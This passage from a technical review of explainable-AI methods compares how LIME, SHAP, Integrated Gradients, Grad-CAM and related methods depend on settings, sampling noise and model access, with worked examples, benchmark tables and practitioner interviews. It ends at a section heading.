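| Text boxes and one background patch | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that patches should follow the structure of the document, and the text boxes did score best on insertion and deletion. But the most consistent segmentation was a 4 by 4 grid that does not follow the text, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes made them less consistent than SLIC. These results suggest that the stability comes simply from having fewer patches. A regression with 16 patches has far fewer coefficients to estimate than one with hundreds, so the same number of samples gives steadier scores.

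Adding a single patch for the whole background cut the text boxes' insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised their deletion score from 0.031 to 0.359. One likely reason is that the white background always stays visible when only the text boxes count as patches. With a background patch, LIME can turn the whole page black, and the classifier has probably never seen such a page. The tests then start from different images under different segmentations, so part of the gap between the rows comes from the tests rather than the explanations.

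Many documents in the collection carry identification codes that reveal their class, a known flaw that classifiers learn to rely on. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important patch in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five patches in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Someone auditing the model with the default patches would probably have missed the shortcut. But the comparison covers only documents where LIME found the code with text boxes, so it doesn't show how often SLIC finds a code that text boxes miss.

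### Comparing a settings effect with seed noise

When a method uses random sampling, two runs with different settings will differ even if the setting has no effect. In the earlier example of Permutation SHAP with ten random orders, the scores of features 1 and 2 each had a standard error of 0.16, so a feature's scores in two independent runs typically differ by about 0.16 × √2, or 0.22. If a new baseline moved the true score from 0.5 to 0.6, comparing one run before with one run after would give almost no evidence of the change.

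*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) makes this comparison on census data. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and then left it unchanged. He rounded each age to the midpoint of a bin before giving it to the model, using 3, 5 or 10 bins of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people. With three equally wide bins, a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old both become 29.2. Each time, he used Kernel SHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people and measured how much the score for age changed. For reference, he reran each method with a new seed on the original ages.

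| Change | Kernel SHAP: median change | Compared with a rerun | LIME: median change | Compared with a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equally wide bins | 0.0215 | 59× | 0.0073 | 3.2× |
| 5 equally wide bins | 0.0033 | 9.1× | 0.0013 | 0.59× |
| 10 equally wide bins | 0.0012 | 3.4× | 0.0001 | 0.06× |
| 3 bins of equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17× | 0.0026 | 1.15× |
| 5 bins of equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9× | 0.0022 | 0.99× |
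| 10 bins of equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4× | 0.0002 | 0.10× |
| Rerun, nothing changed | 0.0004 | | 0.0023 | |

The two methods' scores have different units, so only the ratios are comparable. In four of the six LIME results, the change was no larger than the difference between two runs on the original ages (last row), so the binning may not have caused it.

The binning may still have affected LIME in those cases. Patel used the same seed before and after binning, so both runs drew the same random samples and most of the noise cancelled out. A shared seed is the right way to find out whether a setting has any effect, while a rerun with a new seed shows whether a user comparing two ordinary runs would notice that effect. Both results are worth reporting and require only extra runs.

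The ratios also depend on the number of samples. With more samples, the reruns would agree more closely, so the same effect would give a higher ratio. Patel attributes SHAP's noise to its sampling of feature subsets. Hwang and colleagues found that redrawing the background rows can reorder the top features, so including new background rows in the reference would probably raise it and lower the SHAP ratios.

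SHAP reacted more to the binning than LIME did, but Patel does not call this a fault. He proves that applying Kernel SHAP to the model with the rounding step in front is identical to applying it to the original model with rounded ages and rounded background data, so the model did receive different inputs. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, and the median overlap of the top three features was complete in every condition. Yet between 45% and 94% of people had an unusually large change in SHAP's score for age without a change of class. A lender that reports only the top reasons would hardly notice the binning, but one that tells an applicant how much her age mattered would. The experiment covers one feature, one model and one data set, so the exact ratios may not carry over.

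LIME has a similar setting. By default, it sorts each numerical feature into four bins before fitting its linear model. Patel turned this off for the main experiment because LIME would otherwise have binned the ages in the "original" condition too.

### Settings in training-data attribution

The same difficulty is worse for training-data attribution, which scores training examples instead of input features. It estimates how much each example contributed to a model's output, for instance to find mislabelled data. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods across a range of settings on three combinations of model and data set.

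Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. Many of them invert a very large matrix and add a small constant, the regularization term, to keep the calculation stable. Raising this constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the quality score for one version of influence functions, a classic method of this kind. Settings also interacted. TRAK compresses the gradients to save computation, and its developers had found that keeping more detail could lower its score. Wang and colleagues show that this happens when the regularization is too weak, and that more detail helps once the regularization is tuned. The choice of saved model version also mattered. The version saved after five passes through the training data was best for a small network on handwritten digits but poor for a larger one on photographs.

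Tuning these settings takes a lot of computation when measuring quality requires retraining the model. Wang and colleagues used a score that compares a method's predictions with what happens when the model is retrained on random subsets of the training data. They retrained 50 models per experiment, and standard evaluations take hundreds or thousands. Insertion and deletion only require running the existing model on altered images. To avoid retraining, Wang and colleagues propose a rule that covers only the choice of regularization term, and they report that it works well in several cases.

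### How to choose the settings

Even when a quality score is quick to compute, and so seems the obvious way to choose settings, its own settings can decide the result. The earlier X-ray example can be simplified to two pixels, a on the bone and b in the fracture. Black is 0 and white is 1, and the model's score for a fracture is 0.5·a + (1 − b). In the X-ray, a is 1 and b is 0, so the model's score is 1.5.

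Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives 0.5 to the bone pixel and 0 to the fracture pixel. With a white baseline, it gives 0 to the bone pixel and 1 to the fracture pixel. A deletion test can compare the two maps by removing each map's top pixel and checking how far the score falls:

| Baseline of the map | Pixel removed first | Score if the test fills with black | Score if the test fills with white |
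|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Bone | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| White | Fracture | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A lower score is better, and the baseline that matches the test's fill colour, black or white, scores lower. The test therefore cannot show which baseline is right, because whoever runs it has already chosen one by picking the fill colour. Comparing baselines with several fills at least reveals the problem.

Other scores have their own biases. Overlap with an object's outline is flawed, as Draelos and Carin pointed out, because a model may rely on something outside the object. R² can stay nearly the same when the settings change, or rise because the explanation is fitted to different features. In Patel's experiment, LIME's median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 under every binning of age. It rose to about 0.62 when he switched LIME's own binning back on, but LIME was then fitting binned features instead of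 the original values, so the two scores measure fit to different descriptions of the person.

Judging settings by how the map looks favours maps that people already expect, such as a smooth highlight centred on the object. Čižmárová and colleagues saw highlights outside the brain and suggested that the network might have learned cues unrelated to the disease. If so, the map was correct, and moving to an earlier layer until the highlight fell inside the brain would hide the fault that the explanation should have exposed.

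It is safer to fix definitional settings from the question before seeing any maps, as a lender does by choosing approved applicants as the background, and then raise the numerical settings until reruns on individual cases agree closely enough for the purpose. If the question does not determine a setting, such as the colour of the fill, it is better to try two or three reasonable values and report which features stay important under all of them. Anyone who still tunes by a score should report results on cases that were not used for tuning, since otherwise the reported quality partly reflects tuning to those cases.

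## Which methods need gradients, and what the access buys

A method's settings matter only if the method can run on the model, which depends on how much access the user has. The table sorts the methods by the minimum access each one needs.

| Access | Methods |
|---|---|
| Predicted label only | Searching for a change to the input that flips the label |
| Probabilities or raw scores | Occlusion, RISE, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Permutation SHAP |
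| Gradients at the input | Vanilla gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad over either, GradientSHAP |
| Activations and gradients at a chosen layer | Grad-CAM, HiResCAM |
| All weights or the full structure | TreeSHAP, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation |

Access to a model's probabilities, rather than only its labels, can make a large difference to an explanation. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 40% chance of repaying, and the lender refuses anyone below 50%. Resetting her debt to the average would raise the estimate to 47%, and resetting her income would raise it to 44%. With probabilities, occlusion scores the two features at 7 and 4 percentage points. With labels, both score 0, because the lender would still refuse her after either change.

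Some methods need data as well as access to the model. SHAP needs background data, and the deterministic version of LIME needs the training data. Every black-box method also has to send altered inputs to the model, which may be impossible if a web form rejects applications with a blank income field or allows only a few queries a day.

Requirements also differ within a family of methods. Kernel SHAP needs only outputs, GradientSHAP needs gradients, and TreeSHAP needs the branches of a decision tree. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer according to *Saliency Cards*, but in practice any layer whose cells keep their positions in the image works. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also applied it to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Score-CAM, a related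 method, weights the feature maps by rerunning the model on masked images, so it needs activations but no gradients.

Some requirements are easy to miss because the software runs even when they aren't met. Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass at ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* lists identical insertion, deletion and localization scores for Guided Backpropagation and vanilla gradients on both transformers. The likely reason is that these networks use a smoother unit than ReLU, so Guided Backpropagation changes nothing and returns the plain gradients.

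### A tree with one split

Gradient methods need access to a model's gradient, and that gradient must be informative. For example, a decision tree with a single split might return 1 if x is above 3 and 0 otherwise. At x = 5, a slight change in x leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is 0.

Integrated Gradients usually helps where a function is flat at the input, but it fails for a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 3. With an input of 5 and a baseline of 0, the score is 5 times the average gradient between 0 and 5. The gradient is 0 everywhere on that line except at 3, where it does not exist, so the score is 0 however many steps the software takes. Completeness fails because its proof assumes a function without jumps. A random forest has many small jumps instead of one large one, but its gradient is still 0 between them.

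A neural network can have nearly the same problem. The function 1/(1 + e^(−100(x − 3))) is differentiable everywhere, but almost all of its rise occurs between 2.95 and 3.05. Its exact Integrated Gradients score at x = 5 is 1. Software that takes the gradient at the end of each step returns 0.005 with 24 steps, because no step lands on the steep part. With 25 steps it returns 5, because one step lands exactly on 3, where the gradient is 25. The completeness check catches both errors, and adding enough steps fixes them, which doesn't work for the tree.

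### Ways around a missing gradient

Black-box methods work on the tree. When occlusion replaces the 5 with 0, the output falls from 1 to 0, so x scores 1. TreeSHAP also works, but it compares the input with the training data. If 40% of the training rows have x above 3, the output with x absent is 0.4, so x scores 0.6.

Another option is to rewrite the model in a form that is easier to explain. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) does this for k-nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training rows most similar to the input and takes a majority vote. The vote count changes in jumps, so its gradient is as useless as the tree's.

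With k = 1, the classifier predicts that an applicant will repay if the nearest borrower who repaid is closer than the nearest borrower who defaulted. Equivalently, it predicts repayment if the squared distance to the nearest defaulter minus the squared distance to the nearest repayer is positive. Unlike a vote, this difference changes smoothly with the input as long as the nearest borrowers stay the same. With k = 3, the rule compares the second-nearest borrower of each kind, because the group with at least two of the three nearest borrowers wins the vote.

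The difference also splits neatly by feature. Suppose an applicant has a debt of 2 and an income of 3, in tens of thousands of dollars. The nearest repayer has 1 and 4, and the nearest defaulter has 4 and 3:

| | Squared distance to defaulter | Squared distance to repayer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Income | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The total is positive, so the classifier predicts repayment, and the scores are 3 for debt and −1 for income.

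For larger models, Bley and colleagues write the rule as a small neural network with one linear unit for each pair of borrowers from opposite groups. They then apply layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output backward through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input features.

Their method has a definitional setting, η, which works like a baseline. The scores of 3 and −1 come from η = 1, which compares the applicant with the midpoint between the two neighbours. At η = 0.5, the method compares her with a point halfway between that midpoint and zero, and the scores become −4.5 for debt and 2.5 for income. Debt now counts against her because the reference point has less debt than she does. Bley and colleagues found that intermediate values of η gave the most accurate explanations in tests that removed the highest-scored features, but the example shows how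 much η can change the explanation a lender gives.

Support vector machines present a milder problem. With the usual Gaussian kernel they are differentiable, but the gradient often does not point towards the boundary between the classes. An SVM can be rewritten as a neural network that makes the same decisions, and explaining one of them then takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. Bley and colleagues report that these explanations are more accurate than those of common black-box methods. The rewriting requires full access to the model because it uses the stored training points. It also explains only the decision, because the network's output matches the original in sign but not in size.

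### What "model-agnostic" means

Researchers use "model-agnostic" in conflicting ways. For Boggust and colleagues, a fully agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs. Kowsar and colleagues use the word similarly, and count occlusion as the only model-agnostic method among the eleven they tested. But Bley and colleagues call Integrated Gradients model-agnostic, because it treats the model as a function and does not depend on how its layers fit together.

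*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses "model-agnostic" in both senses. It describes Grad-CAM as model-agnostic in the abstract, but lists it with Integrated Gradients as model-specific in its classification of methods.

The wide sense of "model-agnostic" is reasonable for researchers who work only with neural networks, since Integrated Gradients fits almost any network design. It can mislead everyone else. A bank that read "model-agnostic" and ran Integrated Gradients on a random forest would get zeros for every feature. The narrow sense is more useful for choosing a method, and "needs gradients" is clearer than "model-agnostic" in either sense.

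*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses "model-agnostic" in yet another sense. It trains a separate network that can then explain a new input in one forward pass, without access to the original model. Training does require that access, including gradients, because the network learns from maps produced by several existing methods, among them vanilla gradients and variants of Grad-CAM. Guo and colleagues remove near-duplicate maps and keep those that do best on ten faithfulness tests. The network learns to imitate these maps and to predict how the original model's output changes when parts of the input are removed.

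Guo and colleagues report the best overall faithfulness on 12 tasks, measured by the same ten tests that filtered the training maps. A method trained towards a set of tests should do well on them, so the result is weaker evidence about other measures of quality. If the developer updates the original model, the trained network's explanations will also keep describing the old one.

### Explaining a hosted language model

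Many language models run only on their provider's servers. The user sends text and gets text back. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer. Providers generally do not release gradients, activations or weights for these models, so users can apply only black-box methods.

Whether a model returns log-probabilities or only text has a large effect on how many calls an explanation needs. Suppose a prompt describes a loan application in 20 sentences and asks the model to reply "approve" or "refuse". To score the sentences by occlusion, a user deletes each one in turn and records how the probability of "approve" changes. With log-probabilities, this takes 21 calls, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion.

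A user who sees only the model's text output has to estimate each probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Suppose the true probability of "approve" is 0.8 for the full prompt and 0.7 without one sentence. With n answers to each version, the standard error of the difference is √((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)/n). For the gap of 0.1 to equal two standard errors, each version needs about 148 calls.

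| Method, for 20 sentences | Calls with log-probabilities | Calls with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 21 | 3,108 |
| Permutation SHAP, ten random orders | 192 | 28,416 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | about 155 million |

If the user sets the interface to always return its most probable answer, repeating the question gives no new information. The method then shows only which deletions flip the answer, as it does for the lender that returns only labels.

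Scoring single tokens takes far more computation than scoring sentences. A prompt of 2,000 tokens needs 2,001 calls, and each call processes nearly the whole prompt, for a total of about 4 million tokens. Doubling the prompt length quadruples that total. If the weights are public and the user can run the model, one backward pass gives a gradient for every token at once, with far less computation.

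Log-probabilities belong to exact words, so they can mislead when the model words the same decision differently. If deleting part of the input makes the model write "yes" instead of "approve", the probability of "approve" drops sharply although the decision is unchanged. Asking for a one-word answer from a fixed list reduces this problem.

### What benchmarks found

Gradient access usually saves computation on images too. With the settings that Kowsar and colleagues used, vanilla gradients takes one forward and one backward pass per image, Integrated Gradients takes 50 of each, and occlusion takes roughly 500 forward passes. But combining Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad can eliminate the saving. The combination takes 1,250 passes each way according to the paper's main text, or 125 according to its supplement, which gives different settings.

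It is less clear whether access to gradients also makes explanations more accurate. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presented the LATEC benchmark, which covers 17 methods and 20 metrics on images, 3D scans ("volumes") and point clouds (sets of points in space that represent an object). The table gives each method's average rank over the eleven faithfulness metrics, where 1 is best. The image and volume rankings include all 17 methods, but the point cloud ranking includes only 14 because Grad-CAM and its relatives do not apply to point clouds.

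| Method | Needs gradients | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | No | 9.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| LIME | No | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | No | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Vanilla gradients | Yes | 10.7 | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| GradientSHAP | Yes | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 8.0 | 12.8 | |

On average, LIME did worst of all methods on images and best on point clouds. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the lower dimension of point clouds, which fits the earlier results on sample size. As with LIME on scanned documents, the results on images and volumes depended heavily on the choice of patches. Gradients therefore seem to help most when the input has too many features for a black-box method to cover. But even on images, vanilla gradients did worse than occlusion.

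SHAP methods don't necessarily perform alike. GradientSHAP did much better than Kernel SHAP on images but slightly worse on point clouds.

Individual metrics disagreed badly. Occlusion ranked 2nd on one measure of faithfulness on images and 16th on another. In tests by Klein and colleagues, the eleven metrics did not agree on occlusion's rank more closely than random ranks would for any combination of image data set and model. Averaging over many metrics hides this disagreement.

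LIME and Kernel SHAP were also the least robust methods on images, but some of their instability may come from sampling error, which changes the scores even when the input stays the same.

Kowsar and colleagues compared eleven methods on ImageNet and ten medical data sets, using a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT) and CLIP, a model that learns by matching images with captions. These are some of the results for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, taken from the supplement. Sensitivity is how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

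| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Localization (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Average rank, all metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.619 | 0.223 | 3.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.724 | 0.575 | 4.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.621 | 0.773 | 4.83 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.624 | 0.000 | 5.33 |
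| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.422 | 0.350 | 5.67 |
| Vanilla gradients | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.402 | 0.477 | 9.50 |

Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all eleven methods and the worst deletion score. Its broad highlights quickly reveal a recognisable object, but they also include many pixels the classifier doesn't need. A researcher could therefore rank it first or last by choosing between two tests that are supposed to measure the same thing.

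Over all data sets, the main text ranks occlusion first on CLIP, third on the ResNet-50 and fifth on the ViT. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that CLIP's gradients reflect its training on captions rather than the boundaries between image classes, so a method that avoids gradients does better. They did not test this explanation, and there are several reasons to treat the ranking itself with caution:

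- **Double counting.** Two of the six metrics, both meant to measure localization, have identical values in every row for ImageNet, so the average rank counts the same result twice.
- **Ranks without differences.** On a data set of blood cells, the ResNet-50's localization scores ran only from 0.497 to 0.501 across all eleven methods. Ranking turns these tiny gaps into places from first to last.
- **A suspicious zero.** Occlusion has a sensitivity of exactly 0 on the ResNet-50, which Kowsar and colleagues put down to its deterministic sliding window. But vanilla gradients is deterministic too and scored 0.477, and occlusion itself scored 0.467 on the ViT. The zero may come from the way they measured it.
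- **Conflicting averages.** The main text gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 2.67 on the ResNet-50 with ImageNet, and the supplement gives 4.50. The supplement's figure is the one that follows from its scores.

Klein and colleagues found that method rankings mostly carried over from one network design to another, with the Grad-CAM family and LRP as the main exceptions. Kowsar and colleagues found much larger shifts. For instance, SmoothGrad ranked first on the ResNet-50 and eleventh on the ViT. Klein and colleagues' LATEC rankings do not include SmoothGrad, so the two benchmarks conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

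*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks explanation methods on graph neural networks, which make predictions about networks such as bank accounts linked by payments. An explanation scores both the features of the accounts (nodes) and the links between them (edges). The main quality measure, pertinence, is the share of steps at which removing items in the explanation's order lowers the output more than removing them in random order. The table gives the results for predicting links.

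| Method | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, links | Stability, links | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| LRP | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Vanilla gradients | 0.51 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.75 |
| GraphMask | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 12.43 |

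Gradient × input did as well as Integrated Gradients in about a thirtieth of the time. GNNExplainer and GraphMask, which learn a mask that hides unimportant parts of the graph, were slower and usually less accurate.

Nerini and colleagues say the gradient methods did better than GNNExplainer and GraphMask because those two lack direct access to the model's weights. This can't be the explanation, because both learn their masks by gradient descent through the model. The benchmark therefore compares two ways of using gradients. It left out GraphLIME and SubgraphX, which might have represented black-box methods, because they did not meet its conditions, such as having an open-source licence and scoring both features and links. The results support simple gradient methods over learned masks, but they don't measure how much access to the model helps.

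GraphMask's pertinence of 0.31 does not necessarily mean that its explanations were worse than random, since ties between the two removal orders count against the explanation. Stability measures how alike two runs on the same input are. Nerini and colleagues treat 0 as completely random, but two masks filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.65 on their formula, because all the numbers are positive. The stability scores are therefore less reassuring than they look, and GraphMask's 0.80 is not far above what random masks would score.

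### Gradient maps that barely depend on the model

Guided Backpropagation has the best average rank in the ResNet-50 table, but it failed the 2018 sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues. Those checks replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, or trained a network on shuffled labels. Either change destroys what the network learned about the classes, so a map that explains the network should change too. Several popular methods still produced maps that looked much the same.

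A small calculation shows how this can happen to a method that uses the model's gradients. Suppose 100 filters respond to an edge, and each passes on the value of the same pixel. The output adds up their responses with weights of +1 or −1, which are random because the network is untrained. The ordinary gradient at that pixel is the sum of the 100 weights. Across untrained networks, this sum averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10, so its sign varies from one network to the next.

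Guided Backpropagation discards the negative gradients, so its score is the number of +1 weights, which is about 50, give or take 5. Where the picture has no edge, no filter responds and the score is 0. Almost every untrained network therefore gives the same map, bright along the edges of the picture. The method is deterministic and uses the full structure of the network, yet the map contains almost no information about what the network learned.

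Insertion and deletion tests can miss this fault because edges in a photograph often belong to the main object. Randomizing the weights takes little compute and can check a gradient method before the user relies on it, but the user needs a copy of the model they can alter. For a hosted model, the closest substitute is to explain the same input on two models that give different answers and see whether the explanations differ.

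## What people who choose explanation methods ask for

Someone who wants to explain a hosted model has little choice but to use a black-box method. Most users have more options. When Boggust and colleagues asked eight of them how they had chosen, all eight cited a method's popularity in earlier work.

### Nine interviews

The researchers interviewed nine people for 30 to 60 minutes each to test whether saliency cards were useful. Four came from the researchers' professional network, and five answered an open call in the researchers' organizations and on Twitter. Eight had used saliency methods. The ninth, a radiologist, had not, but was interested in using them for medical decisions.

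Two of the eight users also considered how easy a method was to implement. They rarely compared how the methods work, and they were often unsure whether theirs suited the task. One said that new methods come out every day and that reading all the papers takes too long. The participants then discussed the attributes one by one, said how much each mattered to their work and looked at example cards. These are their ratings of the three attributes covered here:

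| Participant | Determinism | Hyperparameter dependence | Model agnosticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, convolutional networks only | Essential | Nice to have | Unimportant |
| Researcher, many kinds of network | Essential | Nice to have | Essential |
| Researcher, fairness of models on small tables | Nice to have | Nice to have | Essential |
| Method developer, wants methods that suit many tasks | Nice to have | Nice to have | Nice to have |
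| Method developer, studies how users respond to methods | Nice to have | Nice to have | Unimportant |
| Method developer, images and audio | Nice to have | Essential | Nice to have |
| Consultant | Unimportant | Essential | Nice to have |
| Computational biologist | Nice to have | Nice to have | Essential |
| Radiologist | Essential | Essential | |

(Boggust and colleagues did not discuss model agnosticism with the radiologist.)

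For each attribute, three of the nine people rated it essential, though not the same three each time. Even if the nine had been a random sample of users, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Six of the eight users called it essential that the map changes when the model does, so the three attributes were not their main concern.

The radiologist was uncomfortable with maps that change between runs because other medical technology doesn't behave that way. A small area of an image can decide a diagnosis, so a single map could mislead, and comparing several would take too long. The radiologist also worried that a software vendor might set the parameters badly, since developers tune them on research data that often differs from medical images.

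Whether people needed a model-agnostic method depended mostly on the models they worked with. The computational biologist used proprietary models through web pages, where users upload data and get back predictions. The researcher who worked only with convolutional networks could always use Grad-CAM, so model agnosticism did not matter to them. Another researcher compared maps across many kinds of network and needed a method that runs on all of them.

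In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, by contrast, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) match methods to people's roles. They distinguish developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and the subjects of decisions. They recommend gradient-based attributions, LIME and SHAP for developers and validators, and counterfactuals (altered inputs that get a different prediction) for everyone except developers. They present this as guidance and note that one person can have several roles. But the three researchers in the table would all count as developers, and they disagreed about model agnosticism, so a person's role is a poor guide to how much access to the model their method can use.

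The ratings also don't match the methods people had used. According to the paper's list, two of the three people who called model agnosticism essential had used only gradient methods (Grad-CAM for one of the researchers, vanilla gradients for the biologist). The consultant, who called hyperparameter dependence essential, had used LIME, whose explanations depend on several settings. Either these users had not thought about the attributes before the interview, or their earlier tasks did not require them. In both cases, the ratings show what people say when a researcher explains an attribute to them, which may differ from how they choose a method at work.

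### Is variation between runs useful?

One method developer wanted explanations to vary. A model may have several sets of features that are each enough for its prediction, and this developer hoped that different runs would reveal them all, including any that the model should not rely on. (The published ratings nevertheless list determinism as "nice to have" for this person. Perhaps a rating records how much an attribute matters, not which way the person wants it to go. If so, not every vote for determinism is a vote for a deterministic method.)

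Models often do have several sufficient reasons, but sampling noise is a bad way to find them. Compare a model that returns the larger of two inputs with a model that returns their product. Both inputs are 1, and an absent input counts as 0:

| Features present | Larger of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

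Either feature alone is enough in the first model, while both are required in the second. Permutation SHAP with a single random order gives a score of 1 to the feature that joins first in the first model and to the feature that joins last in the second. The other feature gets 0. Repeated runs on either model therefore return (1, 0) about half the time and (0, 1) the other half. A user who took this variation as a sign of two alternative reasons would be right about the first model but wrong about the second.

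The variation also disappears as the number of orders grows. With 400 orders, both models get scores close to 0.5 and 0.5 on every run, although the first model still has two sufficient reasons. If the variation came from the model's alternative reasons, using more orders would make those reasons clearer.

Sampling does help in two cases. LIME keeps only a few features, so if a data set contains both monthly and yearly income, one run may select monthly income and another yearly income. Such a swap is a reason to test whether one feature can replace the other, but unrelated features with similar scores can also swap. The individual samples are useful too. If RISE tries a mask that shows only a dog's tail and the classifier still labels the image "dog" with high confidence, the tail is a sufficient reason for that label. RISE then averages this result with thousands of others, so a developer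 looking for alternative reasons would learn more from a list of the masks that kept the confidence high than from comparing two finished maps.

Searching for sufficient sets directly is more reliable. For the two small models, the four outputs in the table are enough to answer the question. For images, Boggust and colleagues list sufficient input subsets (SIS), a black-box method that looks for the smallest set of pixels on which the model still confidently gives the same output, and returns several such sets per input. They found the original version "prohibitively slow", while a faster version that uses gradients took around ten seconds per image. SIS is deterministic, but its results still depend on the confidence threshold and the value for removed pixels, both of which the user has to set.

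This makes the conflict between the developer and the radiologist smaller than it first appears. A deterministic method that returns several explanations would give the developer alternatives and show the radiologist the same ones each time. Reading several maps might still take the radiologist too long.

### What people do when methods disagree

Most practitioners compare different methods rather than repeated runs of one method. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of them, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

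When asked what counts as a disagreement, 21 of them cited different top features, 19 cited different signs and 18 cited a different order among the top features. Almost all (24) thought that scores could not be compared across methods. Most therefore judge explanations by rankings, which can also change when a single method runs twice, as the repeated runs of SHAP on loan applicants showed. Someone who compares one run of LIME with one run of SHAP can't tell whether a difference comes from the methods or from the sampling.

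Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods and largely removed sampling error by raising the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much. On COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants described by seven features, Kernel SHAP covered all 2⁷ = 128 subsets of features. The methods still disagreed. For a neural network on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders.

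On the tabular data, some of the disagreement was between two pairs of methods. Vanilla gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The same pattern appears in a linear model such as 3·x₁ + 2·x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4. The gradients are 3 and 2, and SmoothGrad returns the same numbers because the gradient is constant. Gradient × input gives 3 and 8, and so does Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. The first pair therefore ranks x₁ higher, and the second ranks x₂ higher. All four methods are correct, because the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each feature and the second measures how much each feature contributed compared with zero.

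Krishna and colleagues suggest that explanation methods disagree more on complex models because these are harder to approximate and each method may make different errors. That may be part of the reason, but the linear example shows that methods can also disagree when none of them is wrong. More sampling won't resolve that kind of disagreement, so the user has to decide which question the explanation should answer.

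Few people seem to resolve disagreements this way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 academics and industry practitioners (24 according to the paper's introduction) pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS. Participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. When explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient × input 7.0% of the time it was. Their main reasons were that one method had better theory or a more recent paper (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

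Matching intuition is the most worrying of these reasons. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race and said this could be a sign of biased data. Someone who rejected that explanation because it looked implausible might have missed the only warning about the data.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or had no answer to disagreements between explanations. The figure covers only the 14 people who said they met such disagreements in their daily work. Seven used personal heuristics such as a favourite algorithm, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

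Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so developers can control how much the methods disagree. This helps only people who train their own models, and explanations that agree can still be wrong. In the linear example, the two pairs of methods would agree on the ranking if x₂ had a larger coefficient, but the model would then make different predictions.

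### What legal experts ask for

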